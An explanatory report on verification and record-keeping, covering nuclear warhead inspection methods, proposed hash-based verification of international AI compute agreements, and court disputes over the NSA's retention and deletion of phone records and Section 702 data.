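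Geelhood and colleagues suggested recording the raw data from unclassified test sources on an external drive, which the host would remove before measuring a warhead. They also insisted that the machine be unable to detect whether it was in open or secure mode, since it could otherwise give correct results only in open mode. This helps, but a warhead's radiation differs from a test source's, and a hidden switch might respond to the difference.

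The INMM paper notes that inspectors would not normally be allowed to examine equipment again after it had measured a classified item. If someone discovers a few years later that the software misjudged isotopes, nobody can reanalyze the old measurements, because they were not kept. Inspectors would have to measure the warheads again, if they still exist.

Inspectors therefore have to do most of their checking beforehand. They can ask for ten copies of a circuit, choose one at random for the inspection, and take others apart. They can also compile the software themselves and check that the result matches the program in the machine. Geelhood and colleagues wrote that if inspectors could not establish that the equipment was credible, it would be much cheaper to trust the host's word about the container.

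Another record covers the time between inspections. For a Russian storage site at Mayak, the plan was to check every arriving container with one device, measure a sample of them more thoroughly with another, and monitor the store with cameras, seals and radiation sensors. Like the ledger of cryptographic keys, this system would track the containers without recording their contents, and it would be no more reliable than the first measurement.

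### The Trilateral Initiative and its successors

The August 2000 demonstration was one of several projects. The largest was the Trilateral Initiative, run from 1996 to 2002 by the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. According to Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative*, it was meant to let the two countries irreversibly place classified forms of plutonium and uranium from weapons under indefinite IAEA monitoring.

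In June 1999 at Los Alamos, the American side showed a prototype that tested three attributes: the presence of plutonium, its isotopic ratio and its mass. Nobody had certified or authenticated it, and its neutron analyzer ran on an ordinary Windows desktop. The political climate changed, and the initiative ended without being put into practice, though it left a draft model agreement.

The United States and Russia designed a successor together, and Russia built it and demonstrated it at Sarov in June 2009. It tested the same three attributes and used a simple open-source operating system, and Russia certified it for use at the site. The August 2000 system had likewise been certified for the American facility. Its builders documented it as if the Russians were going to authenticate it, but White does not report that they did.

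Between 2005 and 2008 an American team took the opposite approach, using as many commercial products as possible. The team argued that neither side was likely to have tampered with goods sold worldwide. The software filled about 400 megabytes, included a version of Windows XP, and needed a script that imitated a keyboard and mouse. White concludes that the commercial products made the system easier to build but harder to authenticate.

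Kowitt and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have now removed the computer. Their equipment fires neutrons through an object and times their arrival. Each isotope absorbs neutrons at particular energies, and a neutron's arrival time gives its energy because faster neutrons arrive first. A digital recorder would store the whole energy spectrum, but their circuit passes signals only during time windows the parties have agreed on and discards the rest before anything can record them. A row of lights shows the number of signals passed, in binary.

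The circuit has about 500 parts, each large enough for an inspector to X-ray or test individually, and the raw signal reaches only 15 of them. It has no software in which someone could hide a switch, and it stores no spectrum that would need to be erased. The team tested it with highly enriched uranium in place of a warhead and depleted uranium in place of a fake. They divided the count in a window where uranium-235 absorbs neutrons by the count in a window where it does not. The ratio was 0.372 ± 0.008 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 ± 0.016 for the fake, a gap of six standard deviations. Since even these counts might reveal something, the team put a uranium foil in the beam. In a real inspection, the host would keep the foil's thickness secret.

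The researchers also ran a digital recorder for comparison, and its ratios agreed with the circuit's. They needed the recorder's raw data to correct results from days when the neutron source was unstable, so they based the main finding on two stable days. In a real inspection the recorder would be disconnected. They have not yet tested plutonium, complex shapes or fakes with the wrong geometry, and the detector and neutron source would still need authentication.

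### Comparing warheads without learning about them

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that lets inspectors see the actual detectors without learning anything about the warhead's design. It is based on cryptographic zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Philippe's paper, which all three co-authored, uses marbles to explain the idea.

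Alice has two cups and wants to show Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, X, without telling him the number. She prepares two buckets, each with 100 − X marbles. Bob chooses which cup she pours into which bucket, then counts the marbles in both buckets. If Alice is honest, he finds 100 in each, whatever X is. If the cups hold different numbers, there is at least a 50% chance that a total will be wrong, however she filled the buckets. Over five rounds, the chance of catching a cheat rises to about 97%.

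In a warhead inspection, neutron counts take the place of the marbles. One suitable detector is a vial of gel in which neutrons produce visible bubbles. Before the inspection, the host puts bubbles into the vials to form the negative of the warhead's image, with many where the warhead blocks neutrons and few where it lets them through. The inspector chooses which set of vials to use with the reference warhead and which to use with the warhead under test. After exposure, every vial should contain about the same number of bubbles.

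Random variation could still reveal the secret, so the host makes the preloads random too. Suppose a vial would record m neutrons on average, and the two sides have agreed on a total of N. The host draws the preload from a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for random counts, with mean N − m. The measurement follows a Poisson distribution with mean m, so the sum follows one with mean N and standard deviation √N, neither of which depends on m. If N is 1,000 and the host hasn't cheated, a vial's total will typically be within about 32 bubbles of 1,000.

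In computer simulations, an N of 1,000 was enough to detect the removal or replacement of large amounts of material, but detecting smaller changes requires higher counts.

The method proves that two objects affect the neutrons in the same way, but not that either is a warhead. The inspectors therefore need a reference they trust, such as a weapon picked at random from a deployed missile. The host must also be unable to predict the inspectors' choice. If the host mixes up the vials, the resulting image may contain secrets.

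The vials are not classified after the inspection, so inspectors could take their time examining them, and under good conditions the bubbles last for years. This is therefore one of the few warhead inspections whose measurements could be archived. But the vials would be convincing evidence only to people who had seen the inspector make the random choice. Because the vials reveal nothing about the warhead, anyone could produce a set with about 1,000 bubbles each without using a warhead. A later auditor would need evidence of the random choice, such as a signed record, and would have to trust the people who signed it.

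### A passport for each warhead

An inspector cannot learn from a single inspection where a warhead has been. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, with Daniil Zhukov, 2025) proposes a "warhead passport", in which the owner keeps the history and sends the other side only commitments to it. Each entry records an event in a warhead's life, with its time, place, operation, personnel and parts. The owner salts and hashes each field separately and sends the root of the resulting Merkle tree. Each entry also contains the previous entry's root, which links the entries in a chain.

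Each root comes with a short zero-knowledge proof that the hidden entry complies with the treaty. The proof might show, for example, that the warhead went to a permitted site and that the journey took a plausible time. At agreed intervals, the other side can also challenge an entry and ask to see some of its fields.

Suppose the United States takes a warhead out of service at its Pantex plant in Texas and then repairs it. Russia receives two roots and can't tell that they concern the same weapon. Russia later challenges the second entry and asks for the operation, the place and the link to the previous entry. It learns from the answer that the warhead was under repair at Pantex. It can also infer that the warhead was there for the earlier event, because the treaty's rules would have required an entry for any move. Each answer can thus reveal more than the fields it opens, and negotiators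 would have to allow for this when deciding how many challenges to permit.

Neither the United States nor Russia would trust the other's hash function, so the scheme applies one from each country and joins the results. Somebody would have to break both functions to forge an entry. Joining them protects secrecy less well, because a flaw in either function could reveal the input.

In tests, a proof took about 37 minutes to prepare and less than 25 milliseconds to check. Perry estimates that 10,000 updates a day for 30 years would take up 22.3 gigabytes on the receiving side. At that rate, the owners would need about 260 of the test machines running continuously to prepare the proofs, which a nuclear power could afford.

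The scheme proves that the records are consistent with each other and that nobody has changed them since, but it assumes they were true to begin with. Perry argues that both countries have good reason to keep their databases accurate, because false records could lead them to lose track of a weapon, and satellites or spies might expose the deception. This argument is more persuasive for a large deception than for the omission of one warhead. A hash chain would preserve a false entry, as with the two disks at Los Alamos. Perry accepts that physical inspections would still be necessary.

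### From warheads to data centers

Several researchers want to check AI agreements in a similar way, and they draw the comparison with nuclear weapons themselves. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) notes that human inspectors at weapons sites remember what they see, whereas designers can prevent computer code from storing or transmitting anything beyond the agreed result. The information barrier is based on the same idea. Harack adds that all parties can inspect every byte of the code. The warhead projects suggest that this is easier than confirming that nobody has altered the hardware that runs it.

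In Harack's plan for very sensitive work, a country first runs its AI computations on hardware that issues commitments to them. Later it brings the original data to a neutral data center that both sides oversee. The center checks the data against the commitments, runs the agreed tests, and releases only the results. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that rules for computation in data centers could not be verified at the time, but could be after five years of serious effort.

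*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty and START as models for future limits on AI and specifies equipment for the first stage, which nobody has built yet. Devices on every cable into and out of a data center would hash the traffic. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, while the operator would store the data and produce it when challenged. A passive splitter in the optical fiber would let the operator see everything sent to the inspectors and confirm that it is only hashes. The design doesn't require both sides to trust any one processor, so it avoids a problem that builders of information barriers faced.

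Inspectors would not have to check every record. If the operator has misreported 0.1% of the records, inspectors who make 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. Random checks work well for detecting a secret training run, which would leave many false records, but badly for detecting a single incident. If one record in a million is false, inspectors making the same 3,200 challenges have about a 0.3% chance of finding a false one.

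### Questions that nobody asked in advance

The comparison with warheads holds best where an AI rule resembles an attribute. A limit on the number of operations used to train a model is a threshold, so a yes or no answer is enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that somebody still has to work out whether the technical rule achieves its purpose. The evidence also differs in kind. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched to the low level needed for a power station or the high level needed for a weapon, but in a data center they would find no physical traces to separate permitted computations from forbidden ones, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025).

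Misuse of a model is harder to define beforehand. Suppose an agency ran every prompt on its Secret network through an agreed test for forbidden topics, recorded a yes or no, and erased the text. The analyst's question about ships in a foreign port would pass. A year later, an inspector general hears that staff have been using the model to look into journalists. If nobody thought to include that in the test, the recorded results can't show whether it happened, and no one can run a new test on the erased text.

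Warhead inspectors can erase more because the warhead still exists after the measurement. If they doubt a result, they can ask to measure the same weapon again, provided it hasn't been dismantled. A prompt is both the object being inspected and the evidence, so erasing it leaves nothing to check again.

The AI proposals are therefore more like the warhead passport than the red and green lights. The operator keeps the data, the inspectors hold the hashes, and the inspectors can ask new questions for as long as the data exist. An agency that audits its own staff has an easier task than a foreign inspector, because it can give an auditor clearance to read the prompts. In either case somebody has to keep the text, which is possible if the ban applies only to certain parties but may not be if the ban is based on time or legal authority.

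## The NSA phone records one court ordered destroyed and another ordered kept

One federal court had ordered the NSA to destroy phone records once they were five years old, the kind of time limit that can apply to every copy of the data. In March 2014, because of two lawsuits, another federal court forbade the NSA to destroy the records. The NSA kept them in a locked archive until 2023.

### The program and its five-year rule

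The NSA began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk after the attacks of September 11, 2001, at first on the president's authority alone. In 2006 the government brought the program before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which authorizes some kinds of intelligence gathering and usually hears only the government's side. The government relied on Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the FBI demand business records for terrorism investigations. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Application of the FBI for an Order Requiring the Production*, the records apparently covered nearly all domestic calls.

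The NSA's head of signals intelligence later told a judge that certain phone companies sent the agency a daily copy of their records of calls to, from or within the United States (Shea, 2014, *Classified Declaration of Teresa H. Shea*). Each record gave the two phone numbers, the date, time and duration of the call, and some technical identifiers, such as a calling card number. The records did not include conversations or customers' names or addresses. Analysts could search them only by starting from a number they reasonably suspected of links to a terrorist group. The court renewed the program about every 90 days.

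Congress required the government to follow "minimization procedures", which are rules limiting what it keeps and shares about Americans. One rule required the NSA to destroy each phone record within five years of collecting it. John Inglis, a senior NSA official, told Congress in July 2013 that information tended to lose its relevance at about that age. The NSA destroyed the records from the first three years in batches in 2011, 2012 and 2013. The next batch was due to be destroyed on March 5, 2014.

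### The refusal of March 7

By then the program was public, because Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked documents about it in June 2013. Six lawsuits challenging it were pending. Parties to a lawsuit in the United States must preserve relevant evidence, and the Justice Department feared that judges would penalize the government for destroying the records. On February 25 it asked the surveillance court for permission to keep them past the limit. It offered to store them where analysts couldn't use them, to give technicians access only for maintenance, and to seek the court's approval before anyone opened them for a lawsuit.

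In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Opinion and Order* of March 7, 2014, Judge Reggie Walton refused to let the government keep the phone records. The government had argued that the duty to preserve evidence overrides any statute or regulation that requires destruction. Walton found no case that supported this. The three cases the government cited concerned companies' own policies on deleting documents, which a company can suspend when someone sues it. The duty to preserve evidence comes from common law, which judges make and Congress can displace by legislating on the same subject. Congress had done so here by requiring limits on how long the government keeps information about Americans.

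The remaining question was whether the statute itself allowed a longer period. It ties retention to the government's need for foreign intelligence. The NSA itself said the old records had lost their intelligence value, and the offer to lock out analysts, which was meant to make retention acceptable, ensured that keeping the records would serve no intelligence purpose. Walton accepted that the government was trying to reduce the risk of misuse, but held that the need it had shown didn't justify keeping the records "even with such limitations". Most of the people in the records had never been the subject of a terrorism or espionage investigation.

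Walton was willing to assume that the plaintiffs' interest in the evidence might carry some weight, but he saw little sign that they were interested in it. As far as the court knew, no judge had ordered the records preserved and no plaintiff had asked for them. The plaintiffs wanted them destroyed, except possibly in one suit, which sought $1 in damages.

Walton also doubted that the government would face penalties for destroying the records. The plaintiffs would have to show that it had a duty to keep them, that it destroyed them with a culpable state of mind, and that they were relevant to the case. The government could reduce its risk further by warning the plaintiffs and their judges first. Walton allowed the government to return with new facts.

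### What changed by March 12

The government gave the warning that evening. It would start destroying records on the morning of March 11 unless a court told it otherwise.

On March 10 the plaintiffs in two cases asked Judge Jeffrey White of the federal district court for Northern California to stop the destruction. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, represented both groups of plaintiffs. It had filed *Jewel v. NSA* in 2008 for AT&T customers, challenging surveillance that went back to 2001. *First Unitarian Church of Los Angeles v. NSA*, filed in July 2013, concerned only the phone records, and its plaintiffs ranged from Greenpeace to gun-rights groups. White issued a temporary restraining order in both cases the same day, prohibiting the government from destroying potential evidence, including phone metadata, until the court had heard full arguments.

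The government went back to the surveillance court on March 11, and Walton granted temporary relief from the five-year rule in a second *Opinion and Order* (2014) on March 12. Some plaintiffs were now actively trying to preserve the records, and another federal court had prohibited the destruction that the surveillance court had ordered. Walton wrote that the conflicting orders put the government in "an untenable position".

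Walton did not retract the view that a general duty to preserve evidence gives way to the statute. The difference was that a judge had now specifically ordered the records kept, at the request of people who said they needed them. On March 21, White followed the restraining order with a preservation order in *First Unitarian*. The U.S. Department of Justice passed that order on to the surveillance court in its *Notice of Order, Dated March 21, 2014* (2014).

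In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 13(b) Notice* (2014), the government acknowledged that from March 5 to March 12 the NSA had held records longer than authorized. The government had suspended their destruction while it waited for a ruling. From March 10 until Walton's second decision, it could not have obeyed both courts.

The conflict might have come to light sooner. White's court had issued a preservation order in a group of related cases in November 2007, and another in *Jewel* based on it. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked the Justice Department about these orders on February 26, the day after the department's first request to the surveillance court. The department didn't tell Walton. In a third *Opinion and Order* (2014), on March 21, Walton wrote that emails suggested government lawyers had tried to dissuade the plaintiffs from immediately raising the matter with either court.

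The department's lawyers may have thought the earlier orders irrelevant because they believed those orders covered only data collected on the president's authority. Walton held that the lawyers should have disclosed the disagreement anyway, because a party that appears before a judge without an opponent has a heightened duty of candor. He said poor coordination within the department might have caused the omission, and ordered the department to explain it by April 2.

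### The rules of the locked archive

The decision of March 12 created a controlled enclave with the following rules:

- The NSA had to store the old records in a format that intelligence analysts could not access or use for any purpose.
- Technicians could access them only to keep them preserved and intact, as the government's obligations required.
- Before any other access for the lawsuits, the government had to give the surveillance court written notice of what it would do and why.
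- The government had to report important developments in the lawsuits promptly.

The government had offered to notify the surveillance court of each access and to obtain its approval. Walton declined the approval requirement, calling it "unnecessary, and probably ill-advised". A request to open the archive would raise questions about fairness to the plaintiffs, the relevance of the evidence and the burden on the government, which were for the judge hearing the lawsuit to decide. The notices would still give the surveillance court an account of each use, held outside the NSA, but any use the government failed to report would be missing.

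In effect, a limit on who could use the records replaced the limit on how long the NSA could keep them. The NSA kept the records, but the people who had used them for intelligence no longer could.

Keeping only the plaintiffs' records would have been less intrusive, but Teresa Shea explained why this was difficult. The NSA would have to search the archive for the plaintiffs' phone numbers, and the surveillance court's rules prohibited searches for numbers with no suspected link to terrorism. The plaintiffs would also have to give the NSA every number they had used, with dates. Each record would still identify the number at the other end of the call, which might belong to someone with no connection to the lawsuits.

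Shea described two ways to preserve the archive as a whole. The NSA could keep part of its old computer system running with analysts locked out, or copy the records to tape. Tape would cost less to store but much more to search. Shea warned that the NSA could not guarantee with absolute certainty that the data would stay intact over the years under either method. Walton's order required reasonable steps to protect the records' integrity but did not specify hashes or an outside witness. A hash held by White's court could have exposed a later change to the records, though it couldn't have restored a lost record.

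### After the program ended

In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection that November and replaced it with targeted requests. In July, The Intercept (2015) reported that only the lawsuits against the program were likely to delay the destruction of the old records.

Bulk collection stopped at 11:59 p.m. on November 28, 2015. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Opinion and Order* (2015) of November 24, Judge Michael Mosman noted that the new law did not say what should happen to the records already collected. He approved new rules that closed the whole archive to analysts, including records less than five years old. Technicians could still use it until February 29, 2016, to test the replacement system. They would look up the same number in the old and new records and compare how many calls each contained. After that date, the lawsuits were the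 only reason to keep the archive.

Mosman asked the government whether it could now delete the records of people who weren't suing. The government answered in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Report Describing the Government's Assessment* (2016) that it could not. The plaintiffs in *Jewel* sought to represent everyone who had been an AT&T residential customer at any time after September 2001, which meant millions of people. The 22 organizations suing in *First Unitarian* had as many as 600,000 members. Courts elsewhere were hearing seven more suits.

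Deleting the records would also have been awkward. Technicians would have had to restore the backups to a live database, search it for the plaintiffs' numbers, copy out the matches and erase the rest. Because the erasure could not be undone, every court would first have had to decide what to keep. If a plaintiff supplied a wrong number, the NSA could have kept a stranger's call records.

The NSA could preserve some other data selectively. In 2017 White told the agency to destroy certain Internet data it had been holding under the restraining order, except communications containing a plaintiff's identifier, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *First Unitarian Church of Los Angeles v. National Security Agency*.

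### Plaintiffs who needed the records they wanted deleted

To sue in federal court, a person must have standing, which means having suffered an actual injury from the conduct they are challenging. The plaintiffs therefore had to show that the NSA had collected records of their own calls, and the best proof was in the archive they were asking the courts to have destroyed. If the NSA destroyed it too early, they might lose for lack of evidence.

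EFF's executive director, Cindy Cohn, wrote in a letter that the department attached to its 2016 assessment that the plaintiffs had never maintained that the records themselves must be preserved. They had "reluctantly" insisted on a broad range of evidence because the government kept arguing that they couldn't prove collection. Cohn wrote that the government could delete the records promptly if it dropped that argument or agreed on a substitute.

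The U.S. Department of Justice replied that it couldn't concede the point, because federal courts must decide for themselves whether a plaintiff has standing, whatever the parties agree. It also wouldn't reveal whether it had a plaintiff's records or which phone companies had taken part, since both facts were classified. Two of the suits asked for an inventory of the plaintiffs' records. An inventory could have served as proof after the records were gone, but the NSA would have had to search for the plaintiffs' calls to compile it, and handing it over would have revealed classified information.

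The plaintiffs never got to use the archive as public proof. According to EFF, White authorized them in 2016 to demand evidence from the NSA, but the government gave them no substantive new information and submitted some material to the court in secret. In April 2019 White dismissed the remaining claims in *Jewel*. The public evidence did not prove that the NSA had collected the plaintiffs' data, and White ruled that deciding whether the surveillance was legal would reveal state secrets. An appeals court upheld the decision in August 2021. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on June 13, 2022, according to *Shubert et al v. Bush et al* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023).

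Keeping the records therefore did not make them available to the people who had fought to keep them. Meanwhile, millions of others who had not sued had their phone records stored for years beyond the legal limit.

### Data deleted while preservation orders were in force

The restraining order came too late for some of the evidence, and it failed to protect some of what remained.

| Data | When the NSA deleted them | Reason |
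|---|---|---|
| Phone records collected from 2006 to 2009 | 2011 to 2013 | The five-year rule |
| Bulk Internet metadata collected under surveillance-court orders | The last of them in December 2011 | The NSA had ended the program |
| Some Internet content collected on the president's authority | November 2011 and February to April 2016 | Accidental match with broad deletion criteria |

The phone records in the first row are the most contentious loss. In 2014 EFF argued that destroying them violated preservation orders in force since 2007. It asked White for an adverse inference, meaning the court would assume the missing records showed surveillance of the plaintiffs.

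The government argued that *Jewel* concerned only surveillance conducted on the president's authority, so the orders didn't cover records collected later with the surveillance court's approval. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Defendants' Reply Brief Regarding Compliance with Preservation Orders* (2014), it said it had met its obligations under "any reasonable reading of the complaints". White had still not decided the matter in January 2016.

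EFF's complaint about secrecy is persuasive whichever reading of the orders is right. The government had set out its narrow reading in secret filings in 2007, and the plaintiffs learned of it only in March 2014. They couldn't ask a judge to settle the disagreement while the records still existed, because they didn't know the government read the orders differently.

The NSA lost the Internet content by accident. McCubbin (2018) recounts in *Summary* that the agency disclosed the loss in October 2017 and traced the dates from its own logs three months later. It expected to recover many of the files deleted in 2016 but probably not those from 2011. It also withdrew part of an assurance it had given the court in 2014, that tapes of the content were in its general counsel's offices. Those tapes held metadata, so the NSA had given the court the wrong location for data it was under orders to preserve.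 Its best guess was that someone had misread a note about paper binders as a reference to the tapes.

There is no known report of a similar loss from the locked archive of phone records. The NSA (2018) announced that it had begun deleting all the call records it had acquired since 2015 under the foreign-intelligence surveillance law, but those records came from the targeted program that replaced bulk collection.

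### Destruction in 2023

With *Jewel* over, the parties in *First Unitarian* agreed on September 8, 2023 to end their case once the government had destroyed the archive. Three days later White signed the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Vacating Preservation Order* (2023), which lifted the March 2014 preservation order. On December 14, the government affirmed in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Defendants' Notice of Dismissal* (2023) that it had destroyed all the remaining bulk phone records, with a few agreed exceptions. The oldest records had been due for destruction more than nine years earlier, and the newest were about eight years old.

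A Justice Department lawyer signed the two-page notice, which does not describe how the NSA erased the records or name any witnesses. Outsiders therefore have less evidence of the destruction than they would for the burning of a strip of key tape, which requires two signatures. The notice also ended the lawsuit permanently. The plaintiffs got the deletion they had asked for, but no public answer on whether their calls had been in the archive.

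Under the exceptions in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice Regarding Procedures for the Retention and Use After November 28, 2015* (2015), the government may keep information from the records that the NSA had already shared under the rules, such as intelligence reports, along with the search results behind it. It may also keep technicians' summaries of their tests on the replacement system. An investigator with access to these files could still check which calls supported a particular report. But if a search led to no report, the government had to destroy its results too, and nobody can now use the archive to find out whether the NSA held records of a given person's calls.

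## NSA compliance databases that held data due for deletion

The NSA kept the old phone records because a court ordered it to. In a second surveillance program, it kept data for its own purposes. Two of the tools it used to avoid unlawful surveillance still contained data from earlier mistakes, even though its rules required it to destroy that data. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had to decide how much of this data an agency may keep to prevent new mistakes.

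### Surveillance under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008, lets the government make American phone, email and cloud companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence authorize the surveillance for up to a year at a time and seek approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, as the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) explains. The government does not need a warrant for each person it targets. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the news site anoni.net, gives an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

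The NSA collects messages sent to and from the email addresses and phone numbers its targets use. It is not allowed to intentionally target Americans anywhere, or anyone in the United States, but it does collect what Americans write to its targets.

In 2015 the NSA could keep most of the raw messages for five years. The limit was two years for "upstream" internet collection, in which the NSA intercepts messages from the internet's main cables instead of getting them from an email company. Deletion at the end of these periods is called age-off. Upstream collection supplied only 9% of the program's internet messages in 2011 but caused a disproportionate share of its legal problems, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017).

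Purging is more urgent. Suppose the NSA is collecting the email of a foreigner in Lisbon. The foreigner flies to Boston on May 3, and an NSA employee notices on May 6. The NSA must stop collecting and promptly destroy the messages from those three days, unless its director finds in writing that they qualify for an exception, for example as evidence of a crime.

One edition of the NSA's minimization procedures also lets the agency keep any data it needs to comply with a specific mandate from Congress or an order from a US court. A similar clause might have prevented the conflict between two courts over the phone-records program. The procedures also let the NSA keep data for one year to check whether anyone has broken into its networks.

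A separate law, 50 U.S.C. 1809(a)(2), makes it a crime to use some of this data. It prohibits anyone from intentionally using or disclosing information from electronic surveillance if they know, or have reason to know, that the law did not authorize the surveillance.

This criminal ban does not cover all data that the NSA must purge. In the Lisbon example, the NSA reasonably believed that its target was abroad. Under the government's reading, that made the surveillance authorized, so using the Boston messages would not be a crime, even though the NSA must purge them. The ban would apply if the NSA had had no reasonable basis for thinking the target was abroad.

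The ban covers use and disclosure but does not mention storage. The NSA might have complied by sealing the data away, as it did with the phone records. But staff consulted the two compliance tools in their daily work, so any data in them was kept for use.

### Purges that missed some of the copies

In 2010 the NSA discovered that its purges had not reached at least one database that analysts used. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* from that year, by Judge Mary McLaughlin, tests then found incompletely purged data in several more systems. Some intelligence reports that the NSA had already sent out may have relied on messages it should have destroyed.

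The NSA's purge process covered only some of the places where the agency stored raw data. A log of these purges could have been accurate in every entry and still have misled an auditor, because each entry would show only that one system had deleted its own copy.

McLaughlin approved an improved process. The rules required the NSA to destroy a purely domestic message as soon as someone recognized it as one, and the government accepted that this also applied to any copy traceable to the original. A copy stored without a link to the original can therefore remain in a system until someone separately recognizes it as purely domestic.

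The NSA had also fallen behind in reviewing alerts that a target might be in the United States. The backlog delayed purges, because nobody could recognize a message as domestic before reviewing the alert. The NSA assigned more people to the work and set deadlines.

The government had told the court that the Justice Department and ODNI, as outside overseers, received documentation for every decision to target someone. Because of a software fault, the NSA had been unable to provide it for some decisions. McLaughlin accepted the government's assurance that the NSA had fixed the fault.

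### The Master Purge List

The NSA keeps a Master Purge List of items that its rules require it to remove or restrict. When employees recognize a message that must be deleted, they can nominate it for the list, and other systems then delete any data they hold from that message.

The NSA has to keep such a list after deleting the data, because restoring an old backup also restores the purged messages, and the agency needs to know which ones to remove again. An entry should identify a message without repeating its contents, much as the Navy's ledger identifies a key without giving its value.

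The list depends on staff noticing the messages that belong on it. The NSA told the court that its staff find certain messages, such as irrelevant ones about Americans, while reviewing data in the ordinary course of their duties. If nobody opens such a message, it stays off the list and remains in the database until age-off.

A message on the Master Purge List may also still exist. If a domestic message showed that a target had entered the United States, the NSA's rules let it keep the message and use this information for "collection avoidance", meaning to avoid collecting data it had no right to. The NSA had to put the message on the list to prevent other uses. An auditor who found the entry would have to check whether the NSA had destroyed the message or only restricted its use.

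Cryptographic markers that record each deletion could in principle make the list tamper-evident, but they would not help anyone find messages that nobody had listed.

### Two systems that kept the data

On July 13, 2015, the U.S. government notified the court that two NSA "mission management systems," whose names are still secret, held information that should have been purged or aged off. Judge Thomas Hogan held a hearing on October 8 and, on October 14, gave the government a week to justify keeping the data. The *Government's Verified Response to the Court's Order Dated October 14, 2015* (2015) describes how the NSA used the systems.

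The first looked for signs that someone had opened a target's account from inside the United States. Compliance staff investigated its alerts. An alert on May 3 might have been the first sign of the trip to Boston.

The second database gave analysts limited information about a target's location. They used it every day to avoid starting surveillance of people in the United States. It also helped them avoid searching for Americans when the rules did not allow it.

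The government argued that old alerts help staff judge new ones. More than 90% of the first system's alerts in 2014 were false positives, meaning that further analysis found no user in the United States. If an email company routes an account's traffic through Virginia every week, for example, a reviewer who can see five earlier false alarms can dismiss the sixth in a minute and spend the time on an alert that matters.

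Old alerts had also led the NSA to treat some new ones as urgent. The government told the court how often this had happened since October 2013, but the public copy of its response leaves out the number. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the old data helped, although they know how often the system was wrong.

The false-positive rate supports the government's case less than it first appears to. If an alert is false, the target was not in the United States, so the alert gives the NSA no reason to purge anything. The agency could probably have kept most of its record of false alarms until age-off without breaking any rule. The harder question was what to do with alerts that had proved correct, and with data due for purging on other grounds.

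The government gave a practical reason for keeping old alerts. The NSA can't know its targets' travel plans, so it can't tell which alerts will turn out to be useful. Checking each one would take a great deal of work, and the answer would usually be a guess. The government admitted that if the NSA kept them all, some would never help.

It also argued that Congress had written the criminal ban before Section 702 existed, and that the two laws should be read together. Both are meant to protect people in the United States from improper surveillance. On this view, it would be odd if the ban took away a tool that the NSA used to avoid such surveillance.

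### A few fields for compliance staff

The government promised that the NSA would start applying the two-year and five-year limits to the systems. It proposed to keep only certain fields of the data due for purging.

In the first system, only compliance staff, technical staff and system administrators would be able to see these fields. Analysts would see a notice that the information had been purged. The public copy does not name the fields, but the government stressed the value of earlier reviewers' conclusions. In the Lisbon example, a reviewer might see that an alert on May 3 had proved correct, without access to the email.

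The second system was harder to restrict because ordinary analysts used it. The NSA proposed to delete the underlying data and some of the information displayed to analysts. It would keep a few fields, including the dates when analysts had looked up an account.

This is a small controlled enclave inside a working database. It protects privacy better than keeping whole messages, and it might preserve most of what a reviewer needs. But an analyst who sees from the notice that the NSA has purged a target's data for early May could guess that the target was in the United States at the time.

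### The court's rulings

The NSA had already lost a similar argument in a 2010 case about data it had over-collected under a traditional FISA warrant, which covers a particular target. On December 10, the court recognized a narrow exception to the criminal ban, allowing the government to use unlawfully collected information when this was necessary to remedy unauthorized surveillance or prevent more of it. Without such an exception, staff might be unable to search for the data they had to delete.

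The government then wanted to keep over-collected data in its mission management systems. According to a chronology of the NSA's violations on the blog emptywheel (2016), the court considered this in opinions of December 2010 and May 13, 2011, and ultimately refused because keeping the data was not necessary for collection avoidance. So by 2015 the NSA had known for four years that it could not justify keeping data in a database just by calling the database a compliance tool.

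Hogan ruled on the two systems on November 6, 2015, in the same opinion that approved the surveillance program for another year. The U.S. government's *Verified Response to the Court's Order Dated November 6, 2015* (2015) sets out the ruling and what the NSA would do about it. Hogan accepted that the NSA's rules allowed it to keep information from domestic messages on the Master Purge List for collection avoidance. But this permission did not clearly extend to other data that the rules required the NSA to destroy. Hogan gave three examples:

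- messages of or about Americans that were clearly irrelevant to the purpose of the surveillance and contained no evidence of a crime;
- messages between lawyers and clients that contained neither foreign intelligence nor evidence of a crime;
- data from intentionally targeting an American, or a person whom the NSA had no reasonable basis to think was abroad.

On the criminal ban, Hogan could not find from the evidence that all the information the government wanted to keep fell "entirely within the implicit exception", but did not rule out that some of it could qualify. The government had asked to keep the data as a whole because sorting them was too much work, and the court could not approve that request. The government had until December 18 to explain how the NSA would comply.

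### What the NSA agreed to delete

The government gave up most of what it had asked for in October.

| Data in the two systems | Proposal in October 2015 | Plan in December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Data past the two-year or five-year limit | Delete | Delete |
| Data from unauthorized surveillance | Keep a few fields | Delete, unless the NSA finds that an item fits the exception and reports it to the court |
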